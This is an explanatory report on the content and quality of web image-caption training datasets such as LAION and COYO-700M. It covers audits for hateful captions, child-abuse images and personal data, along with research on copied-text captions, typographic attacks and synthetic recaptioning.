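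The 2021 audit also found harmless images with obscene or insulting words in their captions. LAION's tags cannot help filter these out. The developers of Google's image generator Imagen audited LAION-400M and reported pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). A Google spokesperson told the outlet that only the first research version of Imagen, which the company never released, had trained on the collection.

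### Hateful captions

In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues examined only captions. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, by drawing 100,000 captions from each file in both collections. This gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

They ran every caption through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for whether it is hateful, whether it targets specific people or groups, and whether it is aggressive. In the main comparison, a caption failed if any of the three scores was above 0.5. The team called the result the Hate Content Rate:

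HCR = 100 × (captions that fail) / (captions checked)

In LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions failed, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. At those rates, the full collections would contain about 1.2 million failing captions in LAION-400M and about 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

The paper's summary gives the rise in hateful content from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en as "nearly 12%", which is a relative increase. The two rates differ by 0.046 percentage points, or about 15% of the LAION-400M rate. The summary's figure is lower because it comes from a deliberately cautious comparison between the top of the confidence interval for LAION-400M (0.304%) and the bottom of the one for LAION-2B-en (0.341%). The difference is very unlikely to be a sampling accident, since LAION-2B-en also had the higher rate at every other threshold tested. Whether it is large is a matter of judgement. LAION-2B-en has a slightly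 higher share of hateful captions than LAION-400M, and between six and seven times as many in total.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison between the two collections. The researchers give two example captions from LAION-400M that the classifier scored above 0.9 for hate. One is a political headline saying that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants, and the other describes a "slave" and an angry "mistress", apparently from a pornographic site. Reasonable people would disagree about whether either is hate speech. The researchers also did not measure how often the classifier is wrong on alt text. If it wrongly flagged 2 harmless captions in every 1,000, mistakes would account for two thirds of LAION-400M's rate. Such mistakes affect the comparison less because the same classifier scored both collections, unless the larger one has a higher proportion of text it misclassifies.

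The team acknowledges this and asks others to repeat the work with different classifiers. LAION seems not to have replied in public.

Kosmos-1 trained on about 1.8 billion pairs with their original captions. If it sampled its sources evenly and its developers removed nothing, even this low rate means that nearly five million of the captions it learned to predict would have failed this test. That is a very small part of its training, and the count doesn't show whether it is enough to change what a model writes.

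Removing sexual images would leave most of the hateful text in place. LAION's later collections give each image an NSFW score instead of a three-way tag, so researchers could check how often sexual images have hateful captions. In LAION-2B-en, about 6% of images that scored 0.5 or more had captions that were probably hateful. The share was only 0.24% for images below 0.5, but nearly all images are in that group, so by these rates a filter that checked only the images would miss more than half of the hateful captions. Some of the captions it would miss described sexual violence against women, although the images beside them were inoffensive.

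### The Stanford search for illegal images

Child sexual abuse material must be counted differently, because each image records a crime and most researchers cannot legally search for it. LAION's 2021 filters dropped pairs that seemed both sexual and related to children. That year, LAION engineer Richard Vencu told a researcher on the group's chat server that LAION had tried to remove such material but there was "no guarantee all of them are out", 404 Media reported.

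For two years the evidence was anecdotal. Then the AI researcher Alex Champandard found a LAION-5B entry whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation, and alerted David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Champandard also noticed that in August 2022 someone had reported a disturbing entry to Hugging Face, the site hosting the collection. A LAION-5B engineer replied to that report seven months later.

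In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) set out to measure how much child sexual abuse material LAION-5B contained. He did this without viewing or downloading any abuse images for inspection, and he explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

The team began with the entries that LAION's own classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. It sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes its fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches, because a single wrong match would have misdirected the next step of the search.

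The team then searched for images similar to the confirmed ones by comparing the vectors that CLIP had already computed for every image in LAION-5B. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn flagged possible abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the most likely ones. Finally, the team compared the exact file fingerprints stored with LAION-5B against a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

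The Stanford team had to be selective because PhotoDNA accepted only about five requests a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team went through more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the total.

The search found 3,226 suspected images of child abuse, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the sources included mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so excluding obscure websites would not have kept out all of the images.

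Thiel considered the count too low. About 30% of the addresses his team checked no longer worked, and abuse images hopefully disappear faster than most. A model trained in 2022 could therefore have learned from images that his team could no longer find in 2023. His informed guess, which he called a "gut feeling", was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

The legal problem falls mainly on whoever trains a model, because they have to download the images. LAION distributes links, and lawyers have not settled whether a list of links to illegal images is itself illegal. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, concluded that anyone holding a full set of LAION-5B images in late 2023 would possess thousands of illegal ones.

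The effect on models is less clear. According to the same report, the images probably influence an image generator trained on them, but such a generator can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. A language model that answers only in text cannot reproduce the images, so the stronger objection is to using them, whatever the model learns from them.

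### Re-LAION-5B and its 2,236 links

On 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down its collections. These included LAION-400M, although Thiel's team had studied only LAION-5B. LAION also said, citing a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that data protection law required people to delete the illegal data immediately.

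LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist with one day's notice, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers normally tell the responsible organisation first so that it can fix the problem. The complaint is fair, although the seven-month wait for an answer to the Hugging Face report weakens it somewhat. On the larger question of blame, Thiel said in the Hendrix interview that LAION could have removed every known image while building the collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. He also thought some of LAION's filter words were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal category that an image model is unlikely to recognise.

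LAION did the most thorough check of any of these collections for illegal images before releasing Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. It compared its stored fingerprints with 14 million from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the British charity Internet Watch Foundation, and 3,114 from Thiel. It found and removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million entries.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. The figure is a valid upper bound on the images that a person could still have reached through known links. That number was likely lower, since Thiel had confirmed only 1,008 working links and many of the links were probably dead by then. But because of how LAION did the matching, 2,236 is not a valid upper bound on all the abuse images in the collection.

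LAION used exact hashes, which change completely if a single pixel changes. If a website shrinks a known abuse image or saves it at a lower quality, the new file no longer matches. PhotoDNA's fingerprints are perceptual, like the pHash codes in COYO-700M, so they usually still match after such changes. Both methods compare images with ones that child-safety organisations have already recorded, so finding new material takes a classifier or a person.

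In LAION's own breakdown, the Canadian list produced 1,129 matches and the British list 18, so together they account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links removed. The remaining links, at least 1,089, came only from Thiel's short list. Exact matching against 16.2 million fingerprints of known images would therefore have missed nearly half of what LAION eventually removed, probably in part because Thiel's team had found altered copies and images that were new to the lists. Thiel's search covered only a small part of LAION-5B, and nobody knows what the same methods would have found in the rest.

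Besides removing these matches, LAION used its NSFW scores to take out many more entries. It released two versions:

| Version | Rule for further removals | Entries removed from LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | NSFW score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Also removes images with an NSFW score above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

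LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the matched images had scored above 0.99, but that is partly because Thiel began his search with the highest-scoring images. LAION's log of the work also mentions 92 of his samples that scored below 0.95. LAION could remove those by their hashes, but similar images that are on no list would pass the first rule. The second version is less likely to let such images through, and it also removes ordinary pornography, which the first mostly keeps.

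The 3% removed from the safer version is nearly nine times the share of NSFW images in LAION's 2021 sample. The figures aren't directly comparable, because LAION-5B is a different, multilingual collection and a threshold as low as 0.45 must catch many swimwear and medical pictures. But the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2021 figure, which is based on 12 images.

LAION gave no separate count of illegal links for LAION-400M. At LAION-5B's rate, it would have had about 160, but this is only a rough estimate because the two collections went through different filters. LAION-400M is still in use, for example in OneVision-Encoder. Copies made before the withdrawal would still contain any illegal links they had then.

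### Abuse images in other training data

Collections other than LAION also contain child sexual abuse images, and the problem can be far worse in those built from riskier sources. Researchers train programs to detect nudity using NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornographic websites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of them were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew.

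That is about one image in a thousand, or some 2,500 times the rate of matches in LAION-5B. Some of the gap arises because the centre's staff also checked images by eye and counted a broader range of material. Most of it probably arises because the images came from different sources. The centre didn't search for unknown abuse images, so its figure is also likely to be an underestimate.

The images had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Researchers trying to keep sexual content out of their data may therefore have relied on a tool trained on abuse images.

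Amazon's figures are much larger and much harder to interpret. In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million reports of child sexual abuse material connected with AI, up from 67,000 the year before. Most came from Amazon, which found the material while scanning training data for its models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company removed the material before training.

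Many people at first mistook the surge in reports for a rise in AI-generated abuse images, because NCMEC's reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI" and Amazon ticked it. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025. All of Amazon's reports were supposed matches with known images of real victims, and none concerned AI-generated images.

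The number of real matches is unknown. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which gave "a high percentage of false positives", but it did not publish the percentage. Its reports left out the images, their hashes and their sources, so NCMEC could not check or act on them. Amazon said it lacked these details because of how it had obtained the data. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes the company's statement that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024.

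LAION matched exact hashes, which produced almost no false alarms but missed altered copies. Amazon used a loose threshold, which would catch more altered copies but also flag a great many innocent pictures. LAION's 2,236 links and Amazon's hundreds of thousands of reports are therefore weak evidence of whose data was worse. Amazon also hasn't said whether any of its data came from Common Crawl, LAION or COYO-700M.

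Other companies also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible abuse images. Anthropic said it searches its data and has not reported any such images from it, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. NCMEC described the number of reports from all companies other than Amazon as very small. The difference could come from cleaner data or stricter matching, and the published figures don't show which.

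### Personal data

There is much less data on the amount of private material than on the amount of sexual material. The most specific count comes from Human Rights Watch, whose researcher Hye Jung Han sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed every link that matched. The pictures were legal, but their inclusion is a problem because a child's family photo can end up in a permanent research collection without the family knowing.

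A single organisation reported the 399 links, first 41 and then 358. That figure is not an estimate of how many such links the collection contains. No equivalent of a hash list exists for private pictures, so LAION could not search for the rest in the same way.

In earlier work cited by Birhane and colleagues, Matic and colleagues ran a classifier on a billion Common Crawl addresses. It put 155 million of them, about 15%, in categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. As an indirect estimate of private data, this is far too high, because most pages about health contain nothing private about a particular person. It does show how much of the source material covers subjects where publishing someone's name and photograph could harm them.

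Photos can also contain private information that isn't visible in the picture. Cameras and phones write EXIF data, such as the time, the device and sometimes the exact location, into image files. Schuhmann explains that LAION's recommended download tool saves this data in a separate file next to each image. Many websites remove EXIF data before publishing a photo, and the training methods used for language models normally ignore it. Anyone who downloads the collection would still have whatever remains.

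Intimate pictures shared without consent are both sexual and private material. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contains a lot of them, but he gave no count. It is hard to see how anyone could count them reliably, because a nude selfie that someone chose to publish may look exactly like one that a former partner leaked. An NSFW filter may remove both, but it will miss leaked pictures in which nobody is undressed.

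Kakao Brain recorded how many faces a program detected in each COYO-700M image, a count that LAION-400M lacks. The *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* suggests using it to select pictures of people for work on privacy-preserving models. The count could equally well be used to exclude such pictures, but this would miss private material without faces, such as a scanned letter with a home address. The card's section on personal and sensitive information gives a general warning about disturbing images but doesn't discuss personal data.

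### What is known about COYO-700M

The published counts above cover LAION's collections or other data, not COYO-700M. Kakao Brain describes the filters it used for COYO-700M but not how well they worked. The *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* says that the process was fully automated, with no human annotation, so it has no equivalent of LAION's small check of 3,456 pairs. It warns that the collection may contain inappropriate material, makes users responsible for any problems, and advises against using the data in commercial products without further cleaning.

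Kakao Brain promised a paper on the bias and limitations of COYO-700M, but a copy of the dataset card dated July 2024, about two years after the release, still did not include it. The audits by Birhane and her co-authors and by Thiel did not cover COYO-700M, so its filters are the main evidence about what it contains.

Those filters probably removed most of the openly pornographic images, since an image had to score 0.5 or less on two separate classifiers to be kept. They probably also removed many abuse images, because nearly all the matched images in LAION-5B had very high NSFW scores, and Kakao Brain's classifiers would likely have rated many of them as unsafe too. But if one image in a thousand were pornography that both classifiers had missed, COYO-700M would still contain 747,000 such images, about half the central estimate for LAION-400M.

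Kakao Brain's profanity lists should have removed many slurs and most pornographic captions, but the headline about Biden and illegal immigrants contains no swear words and would have passed the filter. A fair comparison of hateful text in the two collections would mean running COYO-700M's captions through the classifier that Birhane and colleagues used on LAION's. The captions are public, so this would not require downloading the images.

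Searching COYO-700M for known abuse images should also be easier than searching LAION-400M was. The card describes no comparison with child-safety organisations' lists, but Kakao Brain published a perceptual hash for every image. Thiel suggested to Hendrix that child-safety organisations could compute perceptual hashes for all the images they hold. If they used the same type of hash as Kakao Brain, they could compare the two lists without opening any images, and the search would cover resized copies and images that have since disappeared from the web.

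## Whether scale cancels out bad captions

Scale helps with random errors in captions, as the ALIGN team argued, but not with mistakes that many captions share.

Suppose one in five captions of kettle photos is wrong. In one case, the wrong captions come from random web pages, where one caption in 200 contains the word "clearance". In the other, they all come from shops that put "clearance" in the alt text of old stock. The table shows the share of kettle captions that contain the word, with the typical sampling error.

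| Kettle photos | Random errors | Errors from the shops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% ± 0.3 | 20% ± 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% ± 0.03 | 20% ± 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% ± 0.003 | 20% ± 0.04 |

The sampling error shrinks at the same rate in both columns. With random errors, "clearance" ends up rarer beside kettles than on the web as a whole, so training doesn't teach the model to connect the two. With the shops' captions, a fifth of kettle captions contain the word no matter how many photos there are, and the model learns it as if it described kettles.

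Random errors still have a price. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, calculated it for a simplified contrastive model with linear encoders. They assumed n pairs, of which a fraction η match, while every other image has a caption drawn at random. The error in what the encoders learn is then proportional to

1 / (η√n)

If only half the captions match, the model needs four times as many pairs to do as well as it would on clean data. In general, n noisy pairs are about as useful as η²n clean ones, where η is the share of captions that match. If 30% of COYO-700M's captions were random mismatches, its 747 million pairs would be about as useful as 366 million clean ones. Doubling the collection would roughly make up for this large loss. Real encoders aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide, and it doesn't cover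 mistakes like those in the shops' captions.

### Text printed inside images

Pareek and colleagues consider random mismatches between images and captions the realistic case for web data. In LAION's collections, however, such mismatches seem much rarer than captions that repeat words printed in the image, which are a systematic problem.

A photo of a novel's cover may have the novel's title as its caption. The caption is accurate, and CLIP will probably score the pair highly. But an encoder can match the two by reading the title on the cover, without learning what anything in the picture looks like.

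Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 pairs from LAION by hand, according to what the caption matched.

| What the caption matches | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, which has no text in it | 46.7% |
| The picture, which also has unrelated text, such as a website's name | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the text in it | 19.1% |
| Only the text in the picture | 20.7% |
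| Nothing | 3.7% |

Pairs that match only through text are more than five times as common as outright mismatches. By the formula above, a mismatch rate of 3.7% would have about the same effect on LAION-400M as losing 7% of its pairs, which hardly matters at that size. The effect is probably larger for COYO-700M, which had no CLIP filter.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B. It found text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words were printed in the image. Counting near matches raises the share to 30%, and they probably should count because the program often misspells words.

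LAION's filter is partly why these pairs are so common. Lin and colleagues painted over the text in the images and scored them again with ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that LAION had used. The average similarity of images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas instead only lowered it to 0.326. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so an average image with text would pass only with its text visible.

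The team found fewer copied words in Conceptual 12M, whose creators didn't filter it with CLIP. In that dataset, 6% of caption words were printed in the image. COYO-700M's share may be closer to this than to LAION's, but the team didn't measure it.

### How copied captions affect the encoder

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of these captions by training encoders on different subsets of LAION-2B. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, where the model has to pick the right label for a photo from 1,000 options. A ResNet-50 encoder (a standard, fairly small design) scored 36.0% when trained on 12 million random pairs, 40.9% when trained on 12 million pairs whose images had no text, and 12.9% when trained only on images with text.

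The printed text alone doesn't explain the fall. A smaller experiment with 3 million pairs varied how much of the caption was printed in the image. Every image in the first three rows has text.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| No caption words printed in the image | 19.3% |
| At least 30% of caption words printed | 3.1% |
| All caption words printed | 1.2% |
| Random sample of LAION-2B | 20.4% |

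An image that contains text is almost as useful as a randomly chosen one if its caption describes something other than the text. Captions that copy the text cause the damage, because they let the encoder match image and caption without recognising any objects.

Deleting every image with text would therefore discard many good pairs. Maini and colleagues tried to remove only the pairs in which text was the only link between the image and its caption. Their program finds the text in each image and covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores how well the covered image matches the original caption, and the program drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The encoder trains on the remaining images with their text still in place.

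The test used pools of different sizes from LAION-400M and kept the amount of training the same with and without the filter. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Pool | All pairs | After T-MARS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 16.63% | 20.25% | 3.62 |
| 32 million | 21.90% | 26.73% | 4.83 |
| 64 million | 26.34% | 32.47% | 6.13 |

The benefit of removing these pairs grew with the size of the pool, whereas it should have shrunk if scale cancelled out their harm. The largest pool is less than a sixth the size of LAION-400M, so the trend could flatten or reverse in larger pools.

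The filter also removes good pairs. Among the 500 pairs the team had sorted by hand, it dropped 95 of the 103 that matched only through text, but also 76 of the 234 with no text. The gain still seems to come from the masking, since dropping half the pairs by ordinary CLIP score gave slightly lower accuracy than not filtering.

In another experiment, Maini and colleagues started with 180,000 labelled, captioned photos and added image-caption pairs of one kind at a time. Pairs whose captions matched only the text in the image lowered accuracy about as much as mislabelled pairs did. Pairs whose images showed something relevant to the caption raised accuracy, whether or not the images also contained text. However, each bad pair lowered accuracy more than three times as much as a good pair raised it. The pool was much smaller than a web dataset, so the ratio may be different for hundreds of millions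 of pairs.

### Whether more data or larger models fix it

An encoder that relies on reading text in images is easy to mislead. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photos of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each encoder had to choose between the object and the word. When the team blanked out the notes, the encoders in their main comparison chose the object at least 97% of the time. With the words visible, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 encoders.

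They also compared copies of one encoder design, ViT-B/16, trained on different collections. The copy trained on LAION-400M chose the object 69.0% of the time, and the copy trained on LAION-2B chose it 69.2% of the time. Training on around five times as many pairs from the same kind of source made almost no difference, as one would expect from a systematic error.

The choice of pairs made a much larger difference. A copy trained on a big unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, while one trained on the same collection after filtering with CLIP scored 71.2%. This gap probably exaggerates the filter's harm, because encoders trained on unfiltered data tend to be weaker overall, and a word is less likely to mislead an encoder that is bad at recognizing words.

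The evidence on larger encoders is mixed. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP are consistently better at telling real examples of an object from misleading ones. But in the sticky-note test, the small ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B scored 74.7%, while the far larger ViT-bigG/14 scored 70.9%.

A larger language model can make up for some of the encoder's weakness. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several LLaVA models, all built on an OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. The models scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. However, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that misleading text still lowers the accuracy of several recent multimodal models, and that adjusting their encoders improves their answers.

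Multimodal language models also need to read text in images, such as signs, labels and charts. Lin and colleagues trained versions of BLIP, a model that can caption images and answer questions about them, on 3 million pairs each. On questions that required reading, BLIP scored 15.4% after training on random pairs, 19.1% after training on images with text and 13.7% after training on images without text. On ordinary questions about photos, the scores were 71.1%, 68.9% and 71.2%, respectively. Removing every copied caption may therefore make a model noticeably worse at reading while only slightly improving its answers to ordinary questions about photos.

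### Language models trained on raw captions

In *CapsFusion*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained multimodal language models on the same images with different kinds of caption. The raw captions came from LAION-2B, and BLIP generated the synthetic ones, which were tidier but vaguer. For example, BLIP described a male northern cardinal feeding a fledgling as "Two birds sitting on a tree branch."

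The team also used ChatGPT to merge the raw and synthetic captions for a million images, keeping the names and details from the raw captions and the sentence structure from the synthetic ones. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on these examples to merge the rest.

The language model and encoder stayed frozen, so only the connector learned from the captions. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, a set of everyday photos captioned by human annotators. CIDEr measures how closely the model's wording matches theirs.

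| Training captions | 10 million pairs | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Synthetic | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 |
| Half raw, half synthetic | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Merged | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 |

Models trained on raw captions improved as the number of captions grew, so the ALIGN team's argument is partly right. But a model trained on 100 million raw captions still performed far worse than one trained on 10 million merged captions.

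COCO probably makes raw captions look worse than they are, because a model that writes like a shop listing loses points even when it is right. Wording matters less on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, where the model trained on raw captions scored 48.7%, compared with 49.8% for merged captions and 43.2% for synthetic ones. On the questions about reading text, raw captions did best, with 34.1% against 20.0% for merged and 12.9% for synthetic. The model seems to have learned a good deal from raw captions, but also to have picked up their poor style.

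*VILA* (2023) measured a different drawback of captions, their effect on a language model's ability to handle plain text. The paper trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 25 million images from COYO-700M, chosen for their high CLIP similarity. For comparison, it used MMC4, a collection of web pages that keeps images in place among the text. Every model then had the same fine-tuning on visual tasks.

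They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Pre-training data | MMLU | Average score on visual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 46.0% | – |
| COYO pairs | 28.8% | 51.1 |
| Web pages, split into pairs | 32.4% | 46.4 |
| Whole web pages | 40.7% | 68.7 |
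| Whole web pages and COYO pairs | 40.2% | 69.0 |

The model trained on COYO pairs alone did little better than guessing. *VILA* attributes this to the captions' short text, which averages about 23 tokens. Mismatched captions are unlikely to be the main reason, because the team had picked pairs that matched well. The format also seems to matter, since splitting the web pages into separate image-text pairs did nearly as much damage. Adding more short captions would not fix either problem.

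Much of the loss was reversible. When the developers added a million text-only examples to the fine-tuning, the model trained on web pages and COYO pairs reached 50.9% on MMLU. Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same text examples without images scored 51.2%. *VILA* concludes that the model's text ability was hidden rather than forgotten, but it doesn't report this test for the model trained on COYO alone.

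Other training set-ups do less harm. When Yu and colleagues trained the language model on 10 million raw captions, its MMLU score fell only from 45.8% to 43.7%. *Caption First, VQA Second* (2026) found that a model trained only on captions did as well on text benchmarks as one that also trained on questions about images. That result fits the idea that captions need not damage a language model, but the comparison didn't include a model with no image training.

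*Re-ViLM* (2023) found that good captions were essential for training a captioning model, and chose quality over size when filtering COYO-700M. It dropped pairs with odd text or low CLIP similarity, and kept 104 million of the 747 million.

### Recaptioning

Filtering cannot improve a caption that is accurate but leaves out most of the picture. Scale doesn't help much either, because people tend to leave out the same things. A photo of a panda in a tree will usually have "panda" in its caption and will rarely mention that its legs are dangling. Recaptioning is meant to solve this by having a captioning model write a new description of every image.

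Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) recaptioned DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images, in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* They built a captioning model from CLIP's image encoder and Llama 3, and prompted it to write captions that were as descriptive as possible. The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49. When GPT-4V rated 10,000 captions from 1 to 5 for fluency and accuracy, the average rose from 3.71 to 4.14.

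The new captions are more detailed but often leave out names. For one photo, the alt text was "Western Kingbird", and the new caption described a small grey and yellow bird on a brown branch. Both are true, but only from the first can a model learn what a western kingbird looks like.

Li and colleagues then trained CLIP-style encoders on different mixtures of the two. The last column shows how often the model's first choice was a correct caption for a COCO photo.

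| Share of original captions | ImageNet accuracy | Finding the caption for a COCO photo |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% |

Replacing all the web captions nearly halved accuracy on ImageNet, which depends on knowing the names of things. Keeping just a tenth of the original captions recovered most of the loss. The best mixture depends on the task, and neither kind of caption alone was best on both tests.

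*TIPSv2* (2026) found that very detailed captions also make contrastive training too easy. If a caption lists twenty things in a picture, the encoder can tell it apart from the other captions in the batch by recognising just a few of those things. Switching at random between detailed and simpler captions gave better results. *CLIPS* (2024) had similarly reported that encoders learned more from part of a synthetic caption than from all of it.

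The extra detail is still useful for some purposes. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025), synthetic captions mentioned on average 20 times as many of the tested concepts as raw captions did. *OpenVision 2* (2025), which introduced a family of image encoders, compared both kinds and got the worst results from raw alt text. It used synthetic captions written by a multimodal model that had seen both the image and its alt text. Including the alt text is one way to keep names like "western kingbird".

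Large developers still train on alt text. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training data with more than 10 billion filtered pairs of web images and alt text. Apple added synthetic captions ranging from lists of keywords to full paragraphs.

### Invented objects and gender bias

Recaptioning also changes the kind of errors in the data. Alt text comes from a huge number of people and programs, so many of its mistakes are unrelated. A single captioning model will probably make the same kinds of mistakes across a billion images, and these won't cancel out. This may partly explain why synthetic captions stopped helping in the *CapsFusion* experiments after about 30 million pairs, although Yu and colleagues blame the captions' simple language and lack of knowledge.

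Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, looked for invented objects and gender bias, two kinds of repeated error. They compared COCO's human captions with three sets of richer captions for the same images: one from ShareGPT4V, which used GPT-4V to write long descriptions; one from FuseCap, which combines the output of several vision models; and one from CapsFusion.

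| Captions | Average length in tokens | Captions with an invented object | Gender gap in mentioning objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 0% | 7.0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 3.5% | 7.6 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 9.2% | 9.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 20.7% | 24.9 |

The last column gives the gap between how often captions mention the objects in pictures of men and in pictures of women, averaged over COCO's object types. If captions mentioned 60% of the handbags in pictures of men and 40% of those in pictures of women, the gap for handbags would be 20 points.

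The human captions score zero for invented objects because they are the reference. Some of the rise also comes from length, since a caption with fifteen times as many words has more chances to contain errors. In ShareGPT4V's captions, 5.7% of the objects mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 2.2% for CapsFusion. This difference is smaller than the one between whole captions, but still clear.

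Hirota and colleagues then fine-tuned BLIP on each set of captions and tested it on new images. When the model was trained on ShareGPT4V's captions, 21.5% of the captions it generated mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and its gender gap was 30.5. With human captions, the figures were 4.7% and 7.8. This is fairly direct evidence of inheritance, because the starting model and the training images were the same and only the captions differed.

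The paper also says that models mostly amplify these problems, but the evidence for that is weaker. Even the model trained on human captions invented objects, so part of the increase comes from BLIP's own mistakes. On one measure of stereotyped wording, the model trained on ShareGPT4V did better than its training data. All the images came from COCO, so the results may differ for the messier images in LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

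Later work found far more invented details in web-scale data. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check 1,000 captions from each of several collections, detail by detail. In Recap-DataComp-1B, which Li, Tu and colleagues made, only 29.7% of captions were free of invented details. The figure for CapsFusion was 72.3%, but its captions average fewer than three details, which leaves less room for mistakes.

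The team at the Chinese company Tencent wanted captions that were both detailed and accurate. They fine-tuned a captioning model on about 43,000 captions that people had checked. The model then wrote eight captions for each of many images, and the team trained it to prefer the one with the fewest invented details to the one with the most. Its captions had about eight details each, and 77.9% of the captions contained no invented details.

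They tested the captions by training multimodal language models on 20 million pairs of each kind.

| Training captions | Training captions free of invention | Model's own captions free of invention | Average over 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | not reported | 68.4% | 53.1 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 29.7% | 33.8% | 52.1 |
| Tencent's captions | 77.9% | 73.9% | 59.4 |

The models' rates of invention ended up close to those of their training data. Recap-DataComp-1B used different images from the others, so the comparison is not entirely clean. The average also includes the model's rate of invention as one of the 15 tasks. Without it, the Recap-DataComp-1B model would be slightly ahead of the alt-text model, by 53.4 to 52.1. Poor recaptioning therefore made the model much less reliable without making it worse at most tasks.

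The Recap-DataComp-1B model was worse at recognising things than the model trained on alt text. On 1,197 photos of subjects such as landmarks, plants and festivals, it scored 29.7%, compared with 36.3% for the alt-text model and 43.8% for the model trained on Tencent's captions. Replacing alt text with careless synthetic captions can remove knowledge and add invented details.

Small faults in a captioning model's style can matter too. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) replaced users' captions for Facebook and Instagram videos with synthetic ones. Video search improved, but classification got worse. The suspected cause was repetitive phrasing, which appeared in about 3% of the new captions, so a second language model rewrote them.

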